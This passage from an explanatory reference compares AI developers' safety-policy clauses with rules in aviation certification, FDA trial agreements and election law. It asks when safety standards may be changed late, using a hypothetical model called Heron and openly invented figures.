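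METR suggested such a clause in 2023, and Anthropic's first policy had a narrow one for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any rival that was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and said in May 2026 that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

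| Clause | What triggers it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, 2023 | Other developers' progress poses an unacceptable risk, and the developer has tried every other way to prevent it | Tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work is no longer safe, and keep seeking limits on everyone |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival has crossed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | If it lowers its safeguards, acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
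| OpenAI, since April 2025 | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival has developed or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards only if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, say so publicly, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Strong evidence that all rivals with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their protection, and delay its own models until it does |

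Anthropic's newest clause works in the opposite direction from the others. The company used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals were careless, but it now starts from a lower one and promises to raise it if they are careful. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in cases the policy does not list, and in the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

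OpenAI's clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). The obvious fear is that companies will keep lowering their safeguards in response to one another. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, and on paper they partly do. If every developer must stay more protective than the rival it is responding to, two careful companies can't keep driving each other's safeguards down. But a third company with very weak safeguards can still lead both to lower theirs to just above its own level.

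The conditions also depend on companies knowing how good their rivals' safeguards are, and much of that information is secret. Suppose two developers each block 90 per cent of dangerous requests. Each underestimates the other's rate by 5 points and is willing to lower its own to 1 point above its estimate. The first thinks the second blocks 85 per cent and drops to 86. The second thinks the first blocks 81 and drops to 82. The first then drops to 78, and after ten such moves in total, one of them blocks only 50 per cent. Each has tried to stay ahead of the other throughout, and each could argue that its latest 8-point cut made little difference to the overall risk.

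OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts rigorously is therefore the most important part of its clause, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has done so. Anthropic's check is also internal. If the argument that rivals pose similar risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, as well as the two executives.

### The price of a broken promise

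Some of the sharpest critics of the rewrite agree that Anthropic was right to make it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, and thought this much better than changing the policy just before a release. But he argues that breaking a promise does harm even if making it was a mistake, because other people relied on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, agrees. He calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic should never have published it, but says the company should still answer for breaking it.

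People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. The company had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and Karnofsky points out that the policy had always included the exception for careless rivals. Habryka replied in a comment on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. He says they dismissed his warning that they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. He thinks people outside the company made poor strategic decisions because they believed the promise.

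One of those employees, Evan Hubinger, answered that he had only said the policy was clear about when Anthropic would pause, not that the policy would never change. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then uses a clause in its privacy policy to change the promise and shares all the messages. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic announced its change before it had crossed the relevant thresholds, while the website's users find out too late. But it does show why a right to revise can't settle the matter, because a clause allowing changes doesn't cancel the expectations a company creates when it encourages people to rely on a commitment.

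Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He has asked for specific examples of who promised what and who made important plans based on those promises, and says he has seen surprisingly few. He also denies that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, since this revision took a year of effort. He wants future revisions to be somewhat easier, but not effortless.

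Mowshowitz replies that no court enforces a voluntary promise, so the anger that follows a breach has to. If people judged every change purely on its merits, as Karnofsky asks, a company would face no penalty for breaking a promise whenever it had a plausible argument, and it will nearly always have one. Mowshowitz expects the behaviour of rivals to become "a basically universal excuse". He thinks Anthropic should now say that it is "intending" to do things, not that it has committed to them. He has also promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

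## The view that late changes are acceptable on conditions

Mowshowitz wants a company to face consequences after it changes its standards. Another approach is to set limits on changes in advance. A one-way rule would let a developer tighten a standard after testing has begun but never loosen it. An amendment procedure would allow changes in both directions, but would specify beforehand who must approve them, how much notice the developer must give and what reasons it must publish. A developer could adopt both.

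### The one-way rule

People who want standards fixed early mostly fear that they will be loosened later, and the case for allowing late changes is strongest when those changes make standards stricter. A rule that allows only stricter changes therefore partly satisfies both them and people who want to keep standards open.

A one-way rule needs a careful definition, because switching to a harder test can loosen a standard, as it did when Heron's score fell from 93 per cent to 41. Under the rule, the developer may add the harder test but can't retire the old one, so Heron has to pass both, and it fails the original test.

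Anthropic already follows some softer versions of this rule. It promises to keep at least ASL-3 protections against known biological and chemical weapons. It also promises to maintain protections as its Risk Reports describe them or report any deviation later, and to make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. It says it will "strive to avoid" weakening a Roadmap goal simply because it can't meet it. These commitments still allow the company to choose a more lenient test.

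Criminal law often allows late changes that help an accused person but not ones that hurt them, which is the opposite of a rule that lets safety standards be tightened late but not loosened. But a developer that tests its own model, unlike an accused person, also judges the result.

### Three rules compared

In a hypothetical group of 100 frontier models, ten have a danger that the test chosen in advance covers, five have a danger that it doesn't cover, and 85 are safe. The advance test misses 10 per cent of the dangers it covers. Late checks again find 70 per cent of the dangers it doesn't cover. A developer who is free to choose the test again relies on the most favourable of five independent tests, which clears 41 per cent of models with a covered danger.

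Assume that each advance test wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe models and that late checks wrongly flag 5 per cent. Assume also that a model with a danger the advance tests don't cover never fails one of those tests by chance. All these figures are invented.

| Rule | Covered dangers released | Uncovered dangers released | Total dangerous releases | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
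| Full freeze | 10 × 0.10 = 1.0 | 5 × 1.00 = 5.0 | 6.0 | 85 × 0.10 = 8.5 |
| Free late choice | 10 × 0.41 = 4.1 | 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 | 5.6 | 85 × 0.05 = 4.3 |
| Tests may only be added | 10 × 0.10 = 1.0 | 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 | 2.5 | 85 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) = 12.3 |

With free choice, a safe model almost never fails all five advance tests, so only the late checks hold any back.

The one-way rule leads to the fewest dangerous releases, and part of that result doesn't depend on the invented numbers. If the advance test is the same, a developer that can only add tests will never release a model that a freeze would have stopped. The one-way rule also leads to 3.1 fewer dangerous releases than free choice, however good the late checks are, because both rules allow the same checks.

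The comparison between a freeze and free choice depends much more on the assumed numbers. Free choice does slightly better here only because late checks catch 70 per cent of uncovered dangers. If they caught less than about 62 per cent, the freeze would do better. But if the five tests overlap half the time, the 41 per cent drops to 25, and the total under free choice falls to 4.0. The example favours free choice by assuming that a developer willing to pick the most flattering test for a known danger will still act on every new danger it discovers. If the developer ignored half of these new dangers, the total would rise above 7.

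The last column shows how many safe models the one-way rule holds back. Compared with a freeze, it holds back 3.8 more safe models and prevents 3.5 more dangerous releases, or roughly one safe model held back for each dangerous release prevented. Compared with free choice, it holds back about 8 more safe models and prevents 3.1 more dangerous releases. For a danger like a biological weapon, most people would probably accept either tradeoff. Holding a model back also usually means adding safeguards or waiting some weeks, so the harm is smaller than it looks from the count.

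But each new test makes it more likely that a safe model will be held back. If a model has to pass five independent tests, and each wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe models, 41 per cent of safe models will fail at least one. The same calculation applies to picking the best of five results, except that the error there is passing an unsafe model. A developer that kept adding tests and never removed any would eventually hold back nearly every model, so it needs a chance to drop bad tests, and the natural time is between models.

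Anthropic's decision to raise its requirements and postpone training its next model gives some idea of how far a late tightening can set a developer back. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay of at least six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart, Mathur reported. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. A one-way rule covering that model would let Anthropic extend the delay but not lower the new requirements to start on time.

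### Low opening standards

The main objection to a one-way rule is that it rewards developers for starting with a lenient standard. Suppose Heron's developer can't decide whether to set the pass mark at 60 or at the more lenient 70. Under the rule, it could later lower a mark of 70 that proved too lenient, but it couldn't raise a mark of 60 for Heron that proved too strict. Even a conscientious developer would have reason to start at 70, and a less conscientious one would start there and never lower the mark. A full freeze gives developers less of an excuse to start at 70, because they couldn't correct that mark later either.

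In the example above, suppose a lenient opening standard doubled the share of covered dangers that the test misses, from 10 to 20 per cent. Dangerous releases under the one-way rule would rise from 2.5 to 3.5. The share would have to reach 45 per cent before the rule did as badly as a freeze with a properly strict test. But nobody outside the company could see the share rising.

Anthropic's Roadmap shows how hard it is to tell whether a target was set too low. In February 2026 the company gave itself until 1 January 2027 to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It described this as a research problem and had "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran between April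 and September. The early finish could mean either that the goal was too easy or that the research went well.

The obvious remedy is for someone other than the developer to set the initial standard. A weaker one is to let the company with the best protections raise the minimum standard for the others. Anthropic has a clause of this kind. If a rival adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a serious effort to catch up, though not necessarily a delay. This helps only if some company chooses to adopt a better protection first.

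A developer can also get around a one-way rule by changing the standard between models. Suppose Heron scores 64 against a threshold of 60, and its developer accepts the result and adds the safeguards. The developer then raises the threshold to 70 for Heron 2, which nobody has tested yet. This obeys the rule, but the developer has very good reason to expect that Heron 2 will score about 68. When each model resembles the last, a change made between models can be almost as well informed as one made after the results. A one-way rule therefore also needs an amendment procedure to control changes for future models.

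### What an approver can add

Unlike a one-way rule, an amendment procedure allows justified loosening. In the example of the 100 models, suppose the developer asks to switch tests whenever a model fails the advance test and passes one of the other four. An approver refuses 90 per cent of these requests when the model is dangerous and grants 80 per cent when it is safe. The developer can still add late checks.

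With a good approver, the share of covered dangers that get through is 0.10 + 0.31 × 0.10, or about 13 per cent. The amendment procedure then results in 1.3 + 1.5 = 2.8 dangerous releases, only slightly more than the one-way rule, while the number of safe models held back falls by about half, from 12.3 to 5.9.

An approver who can't tell good requests from bad ones is much less useful. One who granted half of each kind would let through 4.0 dangerous models and hold back 8.3 safe ones. One who granted every request would give the same results as free late choice. Requiring approval is therefore not enough. The results also depend heavily on what the approver knows, what they stand to gain, and which grounds they may accept.

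### How aviation freezes its rules

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can sell a new design. Developing an airliner takes years, and a maker that had to meet every new rule until the last day might never finish. *§ 21.17 Designation of applicable regulations*, in the online federal code (eCFR), therefore requires the design to meet the rules in force on the date the maker applies, unless the FAA specifies otherwise.

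This freeze expires after five years for a large airliner and three for most other aircraft, although the FAA can agree to a longer period at the start. If the maker runs out of time, it can apply again or ask for an extension. With an extension, it chooses a new date and must meet the rules in force then, but that date can't precede the certificate by more than the original period. For example, an airliner maker with a five-year period that applied in January 2020, got an extension and received its certificate in July 2027 would have to meet the rules of July 2022 or later.

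The maker may also choose to follow a newer rule before it has to. If it does, it must accept every other amendment that the FAA finds directly related, so it can't adopt only the convenient parts of a revision. AI developers face no equivalent requirement, so one that adopted a new scoring method because it was more accurate could ignore the stricter pass mark that came with it.

The FAA can still add requirements after the freeze. If a design has a novel or unusual feature that existing rules don't adequately cover, the agency writes special conditions for it. eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* limits these conditions to what is needed for "a level of safety equivalent to that established in the regulations", so the agency can't use a new feature to raise the general standard. Heron's unexpected shortcut to a weapon would be a good candidate for a special condition.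 The FAA also has to find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe, so it can reject a design that meets every frozen rule.

Some late changes apply even to designs that the FAA has already approved, but makers get time to comply. A June 2001 fuel-tank rule covered both existing airliners and pending applications. Makers had until December 2002, or 18 months after receiving a certificate if that was later, to review their designs and develop any necessary changes.

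### What the freeze cost on the 737 MAX

New airliners are often changed versions of old ones, and the rules for those are looser. eCFR's *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations* generally requires a change to meet the rules in force when the maker applies for it. But the maker can use older rules for changes that the FAA finds are not significant, for parts that the change doesn't affect, and where a newer rule would be impractical or would add little to safety. A part can therefore stay under an old standard through successive versions of an aircraft.

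Boeing's 737 first flew in 1967, and the 737 MAX was its twelfth derivative, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The FAA approved the first MAX in March 2017 by amending an existing certificate. Boeing used the rule for changed aircraft to avoid newer requirements for the alerts that tell pilots what has gone wrong.

Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The main cause was a flight-control system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor gave a false reading. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* explains that investigators also cited the pilots' confusion amid a series of warnings. According to CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*, Democratic investigators in Congress found that the aircraft had complied with existing standards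 but was "demonstratively unsafe".

An international panel of regulators found that the FAA's requirements had not kept up with complex aircraft systems and that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). A regulator can't write a special condition for a feature it doesn't understand. An outside body that relied on an AI developer to tell it what was new about a model would have the same problem.

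The panel also found that the process for changed aircraft didn't deal adequately with cumulative effects. AI developers face the same risk when they clear a model by comparing it with its predecessor. If each new model may score up to 5 points more than the one before without a full assessment, after six models the newest could be 30 points above the last one that was fully assessed. The aviation rule does tell the FAA to consider a change together with all relevant earlier ones, which would be a sensible instruction for AI developers too.

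### The deadline that Congress moved

In December 2020 Congress responded to the crashes with a law that tightened certification. It barred the FAA, from 27 December 2022, from certifying any large airliner without a modern alerting system, one that separates warnings from less urgent messages and helps the crew decide what to do first. Boeing had already applied for certificates for two more versions, the MAX 7 and the MAX 10. The rule could therefore affect aircraft already being certified, but Aviation Week notes that, with two years' notice, few people expected it to.

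Certification took much longer than Boeing planned. According to AirInsight, the company lobbied for months for an exemption. It got one in a spending bill that became law on 29 December 2022, two days after the deadline. The amended law, printed in govinfo's *§ 44743. Pilot training requirements* and the section after it, exempts any aircraft whose maker applied for certification before 27 December 2020. In return, Boeing has to fit two narrower improvements to every MAX at its own expense. They are an additional check on the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, the measurement that had wrongly triggered MCAS, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

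It is hard to say whether this loosened the standard. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 no longer had to meet a broad requirement. But the original deadline applied only to designs without a certificate, so it would not have affected the MAX 8s and 9s already carrying passengers, while the new terms cover all of them. A strict one-way rule would have blocked the bargain even if the bargain made the whole fleet safer. An amendment procedure would have allowed it because an elected legislature approved it in public, though the legislature was under pressure from the company and the deadline was about to pass.

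Congress made a clearer mistake by counting the new deadlines from the day the FAA certified the MAX 10, giving Boeing one year for newly built aircraft and three for those in service. The FAA approved the MAX 7 only in August 2026, although Boeing had once expected approval by the end of 2022 (Shepardson and Catchpole, *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker*). The MAX 10 followed on 20 October 2026, so the deadlines fall in October 2027 and October 2029 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

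If the FAA had certified the MAX 10 in mid-2023, the whole fleet would have needed the improvements by mid-2026. Instead, airlines can fly aircraft without them for more than ten years after the second crash. Regulators did require Boeing to correct MCAS before the aircraft returned to service, so passengers have not faced the original danger during that time. Still, a late change should take effect on a set date, because a deadline tied to an event slips if the event is delayed.

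### Drug trials and the substantial scientific issue

Drug regulation has a narrower rule about what can justify a late change. A company planning a major trial can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a special protocol assessment, a written agreement on the trial's design and size. Before the company spends years and large sums on the trial, the agreement gives it some assurance that a good result will count. It does not promise approval, since the results may be poor.

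Section 505(b)(5) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act binds the FDA to the agreement once testing begins, with two exceptions. The company can consent in writing to a change, or the head of the FDA division reviewing the drug can decide that a "substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness of the drug" has emerged since testing began. The division head must put this decision in writing and offer the company a meeting to discuss it.

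The FDA used the second exception against Amarin, whose drug Vascepa lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The agency had agreed to a trial that measured triglycerides in patients already taking statins, and in 2011 the trial succeeded. But large trials of other drugs cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides in these patients prevented heart attacks. In October 2013 the FDA withdrew the agreement, although Amarin had done what the agency asked.

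The FDA had a good reason, because triglycerides were only a stand-in for heart disease, much as Heron's 200 questions are a stand-in for the ability to help make a weapon. But in a much larger trial reported in 2018, patients who took Vascepa had fewer heart attacks and strokes than those who took a placebo, and the FDA approved it for that purpose the following year. Some researchers think the placebo made the benefit look larger than it was. If the drug works as well as the trial suggested, the late change kept a useful treatment from some patients for years, even though it was scientifically justified.

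This exception does not allow changes because of a commercial deadline, a rival's launch, or a problem that everyone knew about when they signed. If Heron's developer had a rule like this, it could drop the biology test after discovering during testing that the answers had leaked into the training data, but not because models had become too good at the test, if staff had expected that for months.

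The comparison is limited because the special protocol assessment binds a regulator, to protect a company from unfairly tightened requirements. With most AI standards, the company sets the rule and judges the result, so it may loosen the rule to suit itself. A similar agreement for AI would have to bind the developer, and someone else would have to decide whether a scientific issue was substantial.

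### How Anthropic amends its policy

Anthropic's procedure is less strict than either regulator's. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. There is no notice period, so Anthropic can wait until the day the change takes effect to publish it.

| | Aircraft certificate | Special protocol assessment | Anthropic's policy |
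|---|---|---|---|
| What is fixed, and when | Rules in force at application, for five years in the case of large airliners | Trial design and size, once testing begins | Nothing for a particular model |
| Who can change it late | The FAA | The head of the FDA's reviewing division, or both sides by agreement | The board, in consultation with the Trust |
| Main ground for a late change | A novel feature that the rules don't adequately cover | A substantial scientific issue identified after testing began | None specified |
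| Procedure | Special conditions issued under federal rulemaking procedures | A written decision and an offer of a meeting | Publication by the effective date |

The clause doesn't distinguish between tightening and loosening a standard, or between changes for future models and changes for a model that staff are testing. It requires Anthropic to record what has changed but not why, although the change log explains most of the important revisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also describes changes since the previous report, including new versions of two capability thresholds. Readers therefore get an explanation of most changes, but only once the changes are in force.

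The Trust has less power over changes to the policy than over other decisions the policy covers. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval to choose an outside reviewer for a Risk Report, a power the company gave the Trust in April 2026. But the board only has to consult the Trust to change the policy itself, including the clause that grants this power. The Trust does choose some of the board's members, so the board probably gives its advice more weight than the policy requires. However, unlike the FAA and the FDA, which earn nothing when a product goes on sale, the board is also responsible for the company's finances.

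Some changes in how the policy is applied may never reach the board. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and can therefore decide what an ambiguous threshold means without amending it. Every policy needs someone to do this, but interpretation matters more in a policy that relies on reasoned arguments more than fixed tests. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of the policy, but not each interpretation.

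On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under it. If changes had required 30 days' notice, one announced that day would not have applied until 13 June. Anthropic would have had to announce the change by mid-April, meet the older standard on launch day, or delay the release by three weeks. Any of these would have given outsiders time to object before the model was on sale.

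Requiring notice for every change would be awkward, though. After the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic issued four more versions in 134 days. With a 30-day notice period, it would have had to announce version 3.2 before version 3.1 had taken effect, and 3.3 before 3.2. A better rule might require notice only for changes that loosen the standards and let changes that tighten them take effect at once. Version 3.2, which gave the Trust its power over outside reviewers, could then have taken effect immediately.

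## What election law says about changing rules late

Election lawyers have argued about how late rules can change for much longer than AI companies have. A party in power can win seats by redrawing districts or changing who may vote, and even an honest change can go badly if officials have only weeks to carry it out. Several international bodies therefore tell governments not to change the rules in the last six months or year before an election. American federal courts follow the vaguer Purcell principle, under which judges should not ordinarily change a state's election rules shortly before people vote.

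### How the Purcell principle began

In November 2004, Arizona's voters approved a law that required people to prove their citizenship when registering and to show identification when voting. Several groups challenged it in federal court in May 2006. The trial judge refused in September to suspend the law. On 5 October, 33 days before the election, an appeals court suspended it, before the judge had given reasons for the refusal. The appeals court gave no explanation, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Purcell v. Gonzalez*. On 20 October the Supreme Court overruled the appeals court, so Arizona could enforce the law that November.

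Deschler (2026), in *Playing the Purcell Game*, a guide for lawyers who bring voting-rights cases, finds three reasons in the Court's short opinion: the appeals court had acted before the trial judge set out the facts, it had given the trial judge's decision too little weight, and the election was close. The justices worried that court orders, especially conflicting ones, could confuse voters and lead some to stay home, a risk that would grow as the election approached. They took no position on whether the law was valid. When the appeals court later heard full arguments, it agreed with the trial judge after all.

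Deschler argues that the Court kept only the third reason in later cases. In 2014, for example, it suspended an order that a trial judge in Ohio had issued two months before an election, although the appeals court there had let the order stand.

The 2020 Wisconsin case, *Republican National Committee v. Democratic National Committee*, had a much tighter timetable. The state went ahead with its 7 April election despite the pandemic, and about a million more people asked for postal ballots than in 2016. On 2 April a federal judge ruled that officials must count ballots arriving by 13 April, even if voters posted them after election day. On 6 April, the day before the vote, the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the part of the ruling that allowed posting after election day. The majority wrote that six extra days of voting would change the nature of the election, that the challengers had not asked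 for this in their written motions, and that federal judges should not ordinarily alter the rules "on the eve of an election".

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, thought that tens of thousands of people who had requested ballots on time would lose their vote because the ballots would reach them too late to post. She also applied the Purcell principle to the majority's own order, arguing that if five days before an election was too late for the trial judge to act, one day before was worse. The majority replied that it would have preferred not to step in but had to correct the error. That is a fair answer, since otherwise no court could undo a bad late order, but the ruling still left Wisconsin's officials with two rule changes in five days.

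### Four conditions for an exception

Alabama has seven seats in the House of Representatives, and 27 per cent of its people are Black. In 2021 it adopted a congressional map with one district where Black voters could elect their preferred candidate. On 24 January 2022 a three-judge trial court held that the map probably violated the Voting Rights Act and ordered a new one. Two weeks later the Supreme Court suspended that order by five votes to four, and Alabama used the 2021 map for the 2022 election.

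Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained his vote in an opinion that one other justice joined, printed with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Merrill v. Milligan* (2022). He did not think the Purcell principle was absolute. In his view, a court might still change election rules late if the challengers showed at least four things:

- The law is "entirely clearcut" in their favour.
- They would suffer irreparable harm without the change.
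- They did not unduly delay their lawsuit.
- The state can make the change before the election without significant cost, confusion or hardship.

He thought Alabama's challengers failed on the first and the last. He also declined to name a cut-off date. The cut-off depends partly on how hard the change is to make, so a court has to order a complicated change earlier than a simple one.

Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, didn't think this was a late change. The general election was about nine months away and the primary about four. Alabama's legislature had passed its map in less than a week, and it could draw on eleven alternatives the challengers had already prepared. The challengers had sued within hours or days of the map's adoption, and the only delay had come at the state's request. She also pointed to two earlier cases in which the Court had let similar orders stand in January and February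 of an election year.

In 2023 the Court upheld the trial court's ruling. Alabama had therefore elected its 2022 delegation under a map that probably broke the law as the Court interpreted it in that decision.

### No fixed date

The Supreme Court has never said how many days before an election is too late to change the rules. Deschler counts back from the election to the lower court's order, and by that measure the period has become much longer.

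| Case in which the Supreme Court blocked a late order | Date of the lower court's order | Time left before voting |
|---|---|---|
| *Purcell v. Gonzalez* | 5 October 2006 | 33 days |
| The Ohio case | 4 September 2014 | Two months |
| The Wisconsin postal-vote case | 2 April 2020 | 5 days |
| *Merrill v. Milligan* | 24 January 2022 | Four months to the primary, over nine to the general election |
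| *Abbott v. League of United Latin American Citizens* | 18 November 2025 | Under four months to the primary, over eleven to the general election |

Part of the growth comes from courts counting back from a date earlier than election day, such as the start of postal voting or the candidate registration deadline. Lower courts have gone further. In October 2025 an appeals court in the South counted from the date by which candidates had to live in their district, and blocked a new map more than a year before the election.

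### Who may still change the rules

In the 2025 case in the table, the Texas legislature replaced the state's congressional map mid-decade, in late August, to win five more Republican seats. After a nine-day hearing, a trial court ruled two to one that Texas had sorted voters by race and ordered it to use the old map. The Supreme Court suspended that ruling in *Abbott v. League of United Latin American Citizens* (2025). The majority thought the trial court had probably made serious legal errors and that it had "improperly inserted itself into an active primary campaign".

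Kagan's dissent criticizes the principle most sharply. If it really was too late, she asked, "whose choice was that?" The legislature had changed the map six months before a March primary. The challengers had asked for a court order before the governor signed the law and, to save time, had given up their right to demand documents from the state. She wrote that the majority's reasoning would let any state hold an unlawful election by passing its law late enough.

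The Texas challengers won their ruling less than three months after the map became law. If eleven and a half months before an election is too late for a court to act, then even challengers who move that fast couldn't block a map passed within about 14 months of an election from being used in it. House elections come every 24 months, so by this rough calculation legislatures would be safe more than half the time. If the cutoff were the 33 days of the original case, the safe period would be about four months. Courts won't treat every case like the Texas one, where the majority also doubted the ruling itself, but a legislature planning a legally doubtful law has a strong reason to wait.

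In June 2026 the Court confirmed that the principle does not restrain states. It had narrowed the Voting Rights Act that April. In May, a week before Alabama's primary and with voting already under way, it lifted an order that had kept the state from using a map drawn in 2023. Alabama switched maps, discarded the congressional votes in four districts and set a new primary there for 11 August. The trial court, having found intentional racial discrimination, blocked the map again, and the Supreme Court again overruled it. In *Allen v. Milligan* (2026), the majority wrote that federal courts should not impose changes close to an election but that states are "free to decide for themselves" whether to make them.

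Justice Sonia Sotomayor said this left officials in three counties at most seven days to move some 600,000 registered voters to the right districts by hand. In 2021, while defending its earlier map, Alabama told the trial court that such work could take three to four months.

Democratic states have benefited too. California drew a map to counter Texas's, and in February 2026 the Court refused, in a one-sentence order, to block it.

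One can defend this arrangement on the grounds that legislatures should run elections rather than federal judges, since voters can, at least in theory, punish a legislature that abuses its power, while federal judges serve for life. A judge working in a hurry may also get the law wrong, as the appeals court did in the original Arizona case. But a late change by the state will confuse voters just as much as one by a court. Deschler argues that the principle should therefore also protect voters and candidates against late changes by states. He also suggests that challengers ask the court to determine the last workable date for a change before it decides who is right, which would make it harder for a state to claim later that time has run out.

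### Rules that name a date

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published a code of good electoral practice in 2002. The code recommends that governments not amend the fundamental elements of electoral law less than a year before an election, unless those elements are written into the constitution or a similarly protected law. As an alternative, the commission's notes to the code suggest letting the legislature pass the change but holding the next election under the old rules if it falls within a year.

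The Venice Commission's *Revised Interpretative Declaration on the Stability of Electoral Law* (2024) says the rule mainly protects legal certainty, so that late changes don't undermine confidence in elections. The fundamental elements of electoral law include who may vote and stand, district boundaries, how votes become seats, and who runs the election and settles disputes. The Commission wrote elsewhere that these deserve special protection because they are more likely to affect who wins. Its *Urgent joint opinion on the draft Law no. 263*, which concerns Moldova, gives another reason for stable rules, which is to exclude "any suspicion of manipulation".

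The 2024 declaration also makes generous exceptions to the one-year rule. Nobody may use the rule to keep a law that violates international standards, or to stop a country from carrying out a decision of its highest court or an international court. It also can't be used to block a reform that meets those standards, if government and opposition agree on the reform and have consulted the public widely. The Venice Commission's *Joint Opinion on Amendments to the Electoral Code*, on Bulgaria, notes that some of the country's late changes addressed problems the Commission itself had raised. Once a government has called an election, though, the only changes allowed are those strictly necessary to comply with a binding ruling from the country's highest court or an international court.

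This rule is almost the reverse of the American one, because it restrains legislatures but allows changes that the highest courts require. It would not have stopped Texas from changing its map 14 months before the general election. It would probably have blocked Alabama's switch in May 2026, since the Supreme Court had allowed but not required the state to change maps.

West Africa's rule covers a shorter period. The Economic Community of West African States' *Protocol A/SP1/12/01 on Democracy and Good Governance* (2001) bars any "substantial modification" of electoral laws in the last six months before an election, "except with the consent of a majority of Political actors". The exception lets parties repair a defect they all recognise. The consent requirement also stops the government from changing the rules alone, although a government with enough small allied parties might assemble a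 majority. According to the African Court's published text, the same article requires states to hold elections on dates or at periods fixed by law. Otherwise, a government could change the rules late and then postpone the vote until six months had passed.

Britain's six-month rule grew out of the Scottish parliamentary and local elections of 3 May 2007, both of which had serious problems. The *Select Committee on Scottish Affairs Fifth Report* says that Parliament approved the order governing the ballot paper only in March, less than two months before the vote. The notes to the *Scottish Local Government (Elections) Act 2009* record that the Electoral Commission asked Ron Gould, a former Assistant Chief Electoral Officer of Canada, to investigate. Gould recommended that there be no new electoral legislation in the six months before an election.

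The Gould principle mainly protects officials' time to prepare. The Scottish Affairs Committee thought many of the problems would probably not have arisen if the law had been ready in time for proper testing. In its reply, in the committee's *Select Committee on Scottish Affairs Third Special Report*, the government blamed the delay on the need to consult fully, but repeated a commitment to have future changes in place six months before Scottish parliamentary elections. A late change made for good reasons and after careful consultation can still do damage, because the people who have to carry it out need time to prepare.

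### What carries over to a model release

The people who wrote these rules did not have AI in mind, and the comparison with model releases is this reference's own.

If Heron's developer raises the pass mark a week before launch, outsiders will suspect that it did so to let the model pass, whatever its reasons, just as voters suspect a government that redraws districts in an election year. The Venice Commission's focus on fundamental elements is also useful for Heron. Those elements would be the capability threshold and the pass mark, because they are most likely to decide whether the model passes. The developer could still adjust the wording of its filters without arousing much suspicion.

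AI developers, like election officials, also need time to prepare, and Kavanaugh's sliding scale suits that need better than a single cut-off. Heron's engineers could add one more blocked topic overnight, but they would need months to build defences against a more capable class of thief. A government should ask for the second kind of change much earlier than the first.

The Wisconsin judge also ordered officials not to publish any results until the extended deadline had passed, so that nobody could vote knowing how the count was going. The Supreme Court doubted that thousands of people could keep the results secret for six days. The idea is still worth copying in AI testing, because a small team of outside testers could much more easily keep Heron's scores from the developer while the team settles a dispute about how to mark the test.

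### A date the developer can move

An election happens on its scheduled day whether or not the rules are ready, so a court considering a late change must choose between a possibly unlawful rule and a possibly chaotic vote. A developer that can't build a new safeguard before Heron's launch can usually postpone the launch, though delay has drawbacks. Kavanaugh's fourth condition therefore matters much less here.

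The developer chooses the release date, so it can also get around any freeze that counts back from release. Suppose a rule forbids loosening a standard in the last 30 days before release, and Heron's launch is set for 1 June. Heron fails its biology test on 10 May. That afternoon, the developer loosens the pass mark and delays the launch by eight days to 9 June, which complies with the rule. A freeze on loosening therefore has to start from something the developer can't move afterwards, such as the first informative test.

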